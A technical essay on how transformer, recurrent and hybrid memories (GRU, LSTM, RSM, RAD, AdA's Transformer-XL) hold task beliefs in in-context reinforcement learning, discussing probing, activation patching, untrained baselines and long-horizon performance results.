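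If this transfer fails, the network may still have made the inference but represented it differently. A new probe fitted on the two-failure contexts could do the elimination itself, so its accuracy would be evidence that the network made the inference only if it were clearly higher than the accuracy of the same kind of probe fitted on an untrained copy of the network.

AdA might also store only the position of the useful sphere. The spheres return to the same positions after each trial, so "go to the left" works as well as "pick up the black sphere". To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter can fit the colour probe on three arrangements that together put each colour in each position once, then test it on the other three. A second probe should predict the position. If the probes can decode the position but not the colour, AdA has probably stored where the useful sphere is without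 a general representation of the rule.

Activation patching could show whether AdA uses the information the colour probe decodes. The experimenter would take two runs with the same arrangement, one in which the black sphere is correct and one in which the yellow sphere is. They would copy the part of the activation that the probe uses from the black-sphere run into the yellow-sphere run, then let AdA play the third trial. If AdA goes to the black sphere, the decoded information affects its choice. If it still goes to the yellow sphere, it may be attending again to its stored activations from the first two trials, so the experimenter would have to change those too.

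## How does a belief held through attention differ from one held in recurrent memory?

When an experimenter patches AdA's current activation, the evidence from earlier trials stays in its cache, and AdA can attend to it again. An agent with only a recurrent state keeps no separate copy of earlier evidence, so it has to build up its belief as evidence arrives.

### A running total and an average

In the family of bandits A and B, each pull counts as $e_n = +1$ for A or $-1$ for B, and the probability of A depends only on the sum. A recurrent state can maintain that sum directly:

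$$S_n = S_{n-1} + e_n.$$

After the update, the agent no longer needs the pull itself.

A transformer keeps the pulls and combines them when it has to act. If an attention head gives all $n$ pulls the same weight, it returns their average, and the network has to multiply to recover the sum:

$$\bar e_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t, \qquad S_n = n\,\bar e_n.$$

The earlier contexts of three and thirty pulls have the same average, so to know how confident to be, the network needs $n$.

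Position embeddings can supply it. Without them, the network can use a fixed start token. Suppose the head attends equally to the start token and to every pull, and the start token adds 1 to a separate coordinate. The head then returns

$$\frac{S_n}{n+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n+1},$$

and dividing one by the other gives the sum. After the three pulls, both numbers are 0.25. After the thirty, they are 0.323 and 0.032. A later MLP has to approximate the division, which gets harder as the context grows, because a thirty-first pull changes $1/(n+1)$ by only 0.001. Lin and colleagues constructed a transformer that counts how often each state, action and next state has occurred and writes the counts into the current token. Transformers can therefore represent such counts, but the construction doesn't show that training finds them.

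Both kinds of network also have to compute $e_n$, because neither the arm nor the reward is informative alone. A recurrent network can compute it during its update. A transformer has to compute it in an MLP before the averaging, so the averaging head can't be in the first layer.

Recurrent networks differ in how easily they add. An LSTM has a memory cell with the update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$, which is a plain sum when the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are both 1. A GRU, a simpler recurrent network, interpolates instead:

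$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t.$$

The candidate $\tilde h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range and the GRU has to store a squashed version of the sum. A state-space model updates its state linearly, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$. When $A$ is 1, the state is an exact running sum of the inputs $B x_t$, and when $A is slightly smaller, older inputs gradually fade. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a model to condense an agent's history into a recurrent state.

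These formulas don't reliably predict which network will count better after training. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, inputs and number of steps. In one task, CountRecall, the agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must report at every step how many cards of one category have appeared. A transformer with the full history answered 99.8% of the queries correctly, and a GRU about 93%. The observation includes a timer, which gives the transformer the number it needs to turn averages into counts, so averaging was evidently not much of an obstacle in this task.

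### What a probe can conclude from each memory

Processing can't add information about the task, so a recurrent state $h_n$ contains at most as much as the context:

$$I(\tau; h_n) \le I(\tau; D_n).$$

The two sides are equal only if the state is a sufficient statistic. They are equal for a transformer's whole cache if the context fits and the first layer's projections don't destroy information, because the cache includes an entry computed from every past transition. Being able to decode the task from the whole cache is therefore unsurprising. It is more useful to find where the network has summarised the evidence and in what form. For example, Fang and Rajan found cached computations in individual context tokens.

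A recurrent state is easier to search because it holds everything the agent remembers. If a well-designed probe finds no trace of an early observation there, the agent has probably lost it permanently. If a probe finds no trace at a transformer's query token, the agent may still be able to retrieve the information from the cache.

A successful probe of a recurrent state is also more informative, because the task information it decodes has survived every update since the evidence arrived. We can conclude that training preserved this information only if an untrained state would have lost the evidence, which may not be the case over short contexts.

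Mikulik and colleagues found this problem when comparing recurrent agents with Bayes-optimal ones. Their agents used an LSTM and faced ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. They reduced the LSTM's state to its main principal components (the directions of greatest variation), keeping as many as the Bayes-optimal agent's sufficient statistic has dimensions. They then trained a small nonlinear network, in effect a probe for the sufficient statistic, to predict the Bayes-optimal agent's state from the reduced LSTM state. The predictions were accurate, and feeding them into the Bayes-optimal agent's decision rule gave nearly the right outputs.

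In the bandit tasks, however, the ideal state could often be predicted about as accurately from an untrained LSTM as from a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network memorises the whole input by mapping each history to a different point in state space. The LSTM's state of 512 numbers had ample room for this, since twenty pulls with two possible arms and two possible rewards carry at most 40 bits. Recurrent networks therefore need an untrained copy as a baseline as much as transformers do.

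Longer delays make the test stricter. If a random network halves the trace of an observation at every step, then after 50 steps the trace is smaller by a factor of about $10^{15}$, far below the precision of the numbers in the state. If a probe can still recover the observation from a trained network, the network retains it because of training.

Predicting the LSTM's state from the ideal agent's worked less well than the reverse, probably because the LSTM keeps information it doesn't need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal agent ends up in the same state after both, but the LSTM may not. Training never rewards it for merging them. Chen and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to order in DPTs, but they measured it in the actions. An LSTM could store the order of the pulls without using it to choose actions.

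### Swapping one agent's memory for another's

A compact memory also makes causal tests easier, because the experimenter can replace all of it at once. Wang and colleagues did so with their own architecture, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM). RSM is a transformer that attends to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and to a summary of four tokens. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary $Z_{b+1}$ from the old summary $Z_b$ and the buffer's contents $X_b$, then empties the buffer:

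$$Z_{b+1} = \mathcal{U}_\theta(Z_b, X_b).$$

When the agent rewrites its summary, that summary is all that remains of the past, like a recurrent state. Between rewrites, the agent can look up individual steps, as a transformer does.

In Dark Key-to-Door, on an 8 × 8 grid, Wang and colleagues replaced an agent's summary at one boundary with the summary of an agent in another room. On its next attempt, the agent visited the other room's key square far more often than it did with its own summary or a blank one. In CountRecall, the agent's answers fitted the other agent's cards until the next rewrite of the summary. The agents followed the specific contents of the foreign summary, which is much better evidence that they use the summary than a drop in performance would be.

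They also fitted linear probes to the summary's 1,024 numbers on 64 tasks and tested them on 256 others. The probes recovered the key's row and column well, but the door's position less well. In CountRecall, they recovered all four counts almost perfectly. A linear probe has little opportunity to learn a complicated inference from only 64 examples, so the summary must encode these variables fairly directly.

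The key-location result is weaker evidence of long-term memory than it seems. The agents completed about 29 doors in 500 steps, or one every 17 steps, so the 32 steps before the probe usually included a visit to the key. The summary could have picked up the key's location from the last buffer alone. The counts are better evidence, because the summary covered 64 cards when the probe decoded them, and the evidence from half of those cards had already passed through an earlier rewrite. An untrained copy would still be a useful baseline, because simple averaging already makes counts linearly decodable.

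The transplants don't prove that the agent uses the directions the probes found, because they replace the entire summary, including whatever else it contains. A more direct test would change only the component that predicts the key's column and check whether the agent goes to the right row but the wrong column.

### The same geometry from different mechanisms

The clearest evidence of how a transformer represents beliefs comes from prediction rather than reinforcement learning. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied transformers that predict the output of hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. With three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The ideal belief moves as symbols arrive, and the points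 it visits form a characteristic pattern. A linear map from the residual stream recovered this pattern. For bandits A and B, the beliefs would instead lie on a line between certainty of A and certainty of B.

The paper found that the belief is generally spread across the layers at each position, so reading only the last layer can miss part of it. This is consistent with the example of bandits A and C, which a DPT may have to distinguish in its middle layers but not at its output.

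The paper also mentions later work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same processes. A recurrent network updates its previous belief with each symbol, whereas a transformer can recompute the belief at every position from the cached tokens. If both end up with the same arrangement of beliefs, the arrangement reflects the prediction problem, and finding it can't show how a network computes its belief. But a network can solve a process perfectly without representing the geometry linearly, and the paper cites a transformer with hand-picked weights that does so for one of the processes.

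These processes test a different ability from task inference. Their hidden state keeps changing, so old symbols soon lose their relevance, which may be why a baseline with only four tokens did so well in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. A task stays fixed, so an old pull counts as much as a recent one and the network has to keep a running total. Finding belief geometry for a hidden Markov model is therefore weak evidence that a transformer can combine observations over hundreds of steps.

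Training also puts less pressure on a transformer than on a recurrent network to gather its whole belief in one vector, because the transformer can read from its cache later. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) provides some evidence of this. Its network learns to predict both the next token after a prefix and the previous token before a suffix, which encourages it to condense the prefix into a complete summary. In a task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, small nonlinear probes trained on a single hidden state could predict all the future tokens. When a network was trained on forward prediction alone, its hidden state lacked some of this information and also contained less about the graph.

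But the information may be missing simply because the transformer hasn't solved the puzzle and so has no path to represent. Conventional forward-only transformers struggle with puzzles of this kind. Finding the same gap in two networks that both solve the puzzle would be stronger evidence.

### Between a cache and a state

AdA's memory is between a full cache and a recurrent state. It uses a Transformer-XL, which processes experience in segments and keeps a limited number of past activations for each layer to attend to. If each of $L$ layers can reach back $M$ steps, information can travel up to $M \times L$ steps. For example, a first-layer activation at step 600 can take in information from step 300, and a second-layer activation at step 900 can then get that information by attending to the activation at step 600.

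This relay works only if the intermediate activation already contains the information before a later action depends on it. In Dark Room with a long enough delay, the activation at step 600 would have to include the goal's location even if that location didn't affect the action at that step. A Transformer-XL therefore has the same problem as a recurrent network when it can no longer attend to evidence directly, because it must select in advance what to keep. But unlike a recurrent state, the relay ends after $L$ stages.

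*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared three memories in networks of the same total size:

- a GRU;
- a GRU that could also attend to 64 of its own past states, one from every eighth step;
- a Transformer-XL.

The Transformer-XL adapted best over repeated trials, and adding attention to the GRU closed most of the gap between them. The researchers conclude that a recurrent network alone cannot adapt in this 3D world. They trained each architecture only once because results had varied little between runs.

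In the bandit, the attention-equipped GRU would store old totals, such as $S_8$, $S_{16}$ and $S_{24}$. If its current state has lost some information, an older state may still contain it. The gain from attention therefore suggests that the plain GRU had trouble keeping information over many steps, or that it was hard to train to do so, but we can't tell which from the rewards.

The team also varied the length of the Transformer-XL's memory from 100 to 700 cached activations, which with six layers gives a theoretical reach of 600 to 4,200 steps. Longer memories improved performance, especially when AdA had many trials and on the tasks where it scored lowest. Five trials take at most 1,500 steps, since no trial lasts more than 300. But performance on five trials still improved as the reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though 1,800 should have been enough to cover all five.

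Their explanation is that the transformer can more easily use activations it can attend to directly than information stored only implicitly in later activations. The numbers are consistent with this, since a theoretical reach of 1,800 steps corresponds to 300 cached activations, which cover one trial of the longest kind, and 700 activations cover a little over two. But they note that a longer memory adds capacity even when the whole episode already fits, so better access to old evidence may not account for all of the improvement.

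Placing a GRU before the Transformer-XL and storing only some of the GRU's outputs lets the transformer attend over four times as many trials with the same amount of computation. The GRU summarises the steps between stored outputs. Adding the GRU alone changed little, and the longer memory helped only when training included up to 24 trials per task instead of 6. The agent therefore needs both a memory that can hold old evidence and training tasks in which that evidence is useful.

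For a probing study of AdA, how far back attention can reach directly would matter more than how far back it can reach in theory. A ten-second trial takes 75 steps, so 300 cached activations cover four such trials. A 40-second trial fills the whole cache, leaving no room for anything earlier. If a hidden rule can be decoded from the current activation just after the evidence for it has left the cache, later activations must have carried that information forward, much as in a recurrent network.

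### When the context overflows

An AD transformer usually drops the oldest transitions when its window is full. In the bandit, a window of ten pulls replaces the total with the sum of the last ten. If the bandit is A, this sum averages 6 and doesn't grow. That is almost always enough to identify A, but a run of unlucky pulls can reverse the belief however many earlier pulls supported it. Losing old transitions is more serious in tasks where the decisive evidence appears only once.

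Ma and colleagues designed Recurrent Algorithm Distillation (RAD) for such cases. RAD keeps recent transitions in a working memory. When this fills up, a second transformer compresses the older contents into a fixed number of vectors, called latent tokens. A gate $g$ then blends the compressed result $c$, plus a small learned correction $\delta$, with the old latent tokens $z$:

$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g \odot (c+\delta).$$

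This is the GRU's interpolation again, with a transformer supplying the candidate.

They tested RAD on a bandit with a long interruption. The agent makes 50 pulls, goes through meaningless steps with random actions and no reward, then makes 50 more pulls on the same bandit. An observation marks these steps, so a network can easily learn to ignore them. They trained all the networks with an interruption of 50 steps and tested them on new bandits with interruptions of 0, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

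| Network | Memory | No interruption | 50 steps | 100 and 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD, short window | last 50 transitions | learns like UCB | has to explore again | has to explore again |
| AD, long window | last 300 transitions | learns like UCB | retains what it learned | gets much worse |
| RAD | 15 latent tokens and up to 50 transitions | learns like UCB | lower regret than long-window AD | matches UCB |

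Theory predicts the short-window result, since every informative pull has left the window by the end of the interruption. The long-window network's decline is more surprising, because all the evidence still fits in its window, but position embeddings may explain it. Each transition takes up three tokens and the training sequences had 150 transitions, so the network never trained on positions beyond 450. An interruption of 200 steps takes it up to position 900. RAD restarts its position count after each compression, so it stays within the positions it saw in training. Its advantage here may therefore come from how it numbers its tokens rather than from a better summary of the evidence.

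RAD also did better than AD in Dark Room, with less than a fifth of the computation per action. In Dark Key-to-Door, it collected more reward than AD but less than a DPT trained with optimal actions as labels. When Ma and colleagues replaced the compressor with a variational autoencoder, performance did not improve. The autoencoder's distribution over latent vectors is not necessarily a belief over tasks, but the result does not support the idea that making the memory explicitly probabilistic helps. The experiments measure reward and regret, so they don't show whether the latent tokens contain the arms' average payouts, the pull counts, or only the arm to choose next.

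### Running far beyond the training length

Wang and colleagues ran their trained agents for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. The table shows the results for Dark Key-to-Door and how much memory each agent used by the end. Memo is a transformer that adds four summary tokens for each segment of experience and keeps them all.

| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps, same room | Doors per new room |
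|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| RSM, summary reset at each boundary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

At the training length, the GRU did as well as the transformers with a tiny fraction of their memory. After 4,000 steps in the same room, it completed far more doors than the full-history transformer. The gap was even larger in MazeRunner, where the agent has to reach three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. In the last 500 steps on a single repeated maze, the GRU reached 19.1 goals, RSM reached 26.6, and the full-history transformer reached 0.8.

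The transformer still had every transition in its cache, but its context was much longer than any it had trained on. To test whether accumulated history caused the decline, Wang and colleagues cleared each agent's memory at every new attempt in the maze. Memo then stayed at about 22 goals per 500 steps. The full-history transformer still fell from 3.6 to 0.7, so its retained history can't be the whole explanation.

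A running total has its own problem over long runs. In bandit A it grows by 0.6 per pull on average, so after eight times the training length it is about eight times larger than the network has learned to handle. An average always stays between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues tested a related difference by building a version of RSM that adds each new summary to the old one:

$$Z_{b+1} = Z_b + P_\theta(W_b),$$

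where $W_b$ is the transformer's output at the write positions and $P_\theta$ is a linear map plus a constant. The standard version drops the first term, and its summary can never exceed a fixed size. On the repeated maze, the additive summaries grew tens of times larger than the standard ones and drifted in one direction, and performance fell to 5.0 goals. In Dark Key-to-Door, however, the additive version did just as well as the standard one over all 4,000 steps, so growth is not always harmful. The experiment doesn't establish that it caused the failure in the maze.

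### When the task changes partway through

Suppose a learner has a total of +10 in favor of bandit A when the bandit silently switches to B. If the learner assumes the task never changes, it needs eleven contrary results in a row before it rates B as more likely. This is true whether it keeps a running total or multiplies an average by $n$, because both give the same sum.

If the bandit switches with a probability of 1% before each pull, the ideal belief first allows for a switch and then takes the new result into account:

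$$p \leftarrow 0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p).$$

Before any pull, this belief can never exceed 0.99, and four contrary results in a row are enough to make B more likely. A simpler approximation lets the total leak:

$$S_n = \lambda S_{n-1} + e_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lambda^{\,n-t} e_t.$$

An attention head whose weights declined with the age of each pull would also compute the sum on the right, up to a constant factor. So neither mechanism is inherently better at revising a belief. How well a network does this depends on whether it learned during training to discount old evidence.

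Wang and colleagues trained agents on tasks that never change, then moved them to a new room every 500 steps without resetting their memory. RSM completed at least one door in 34% of the later rooms, while the other agents that kept memories of the old room did so in at most 15%. Resetting RSM's summary at each room change raised its rate to 72%, although it then couldn't repeat its success. Having an outdated belief about the key was apparently worse for RSM than having none.

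In MazeRunner the maze changed every 1,000 steps but the scrambled controls stayed the same, so part of the old memory remained useful. RSM took about 200 steps to finish its first attempt in each new maze, as it had in the first maze. The GRU took about 300 steps, and the transformers with growing memories took at least 370.

A probe could show why the agent fails in the new rooms. After the agent has found the new key, the experimenter would decode the key's position from the summary. If the probe returns the old square, the memory has failed to update. If it returns the new square while the agent keeps walking to the old one, the belief is current but the agent fails to act on it correctly. The experimenter would have to fit the probe on contexts that include changes of room, because a probe fitted only on contexts with one key might misread a summary that contains traces of two.

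### Running the same probe on both

These performance gaps don't show which architecture holds the better belief. The GRU fell far behind in AdA's world but kept up in Dark Key-to-Door, so the ranking depends on the environment. AdA's world also requires interpreting images and controlling movement, and a GRU could fail at either while inferring the hidden rule correctly. In the long runs, the transformers failed even though the evidence was still in memory.

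A direct comparison would train both architectures on the same tasks and apply the same probe to each. No such study appears to exist for in-context reinforcement learning as of October 2026. The closest is *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), in which networks read sample strings from an unfamiliar formal language and have to continue in it. The strings are generated by a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states and emits symbols. The automaton corresponds to the task, but there are no actions or rewards.

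The researchers trained probes to predict how often particular sequences of symbols had occurred in the context. For sequences of two and three symbols, the probes did substantially better on transformers than on the other architectures. The researchers also probed pairs of activations for whether the automaton had been in the same state at both moments. Comparing pairs avoids relying on state labels, which are arbitrary and differ between languages. These probes also did better on transformers than on the other architectures.

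The result may not carry over to bandits. There are many possible sequences of three symbols, and a recurrent network has to keep a count for each one in case it matters later, whereas a transformer can look up the matching sequences when it needs them. Bandits A and B require only one number, which a recurrent state should store easily. Dark Room is in between. Until the first reward, the agent has to remember which of up to 81 squares it has visited, but afterwards it needs only one pair of coordinates. If the difference comes from how much a network has to store in advance, the transformer's advantage should be largest before the agent finds the goal and shrink afterwards.

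To test this, an experimenter could train an LSTM and a transformer on the same Dark Room data and give both the same contexts, collected by a policy with no access to the goal. A probe would then predict the visited squares or the goal from either the LSTM's state or the transformer's activation at the last context token, before the query state arrives. For a fair comparison, the two vectors should have equal length, and the experimenter should also probe untrained copies of both networks. If the probe scores higher on the LSTM, the LSTM's vector represents the task more completely, but the transformer may still be able to compute the missing part from its cache once it receives the query. The experimenter should therefore also probe the query token's activation after each layer, with the query state chosen independently of the goal.
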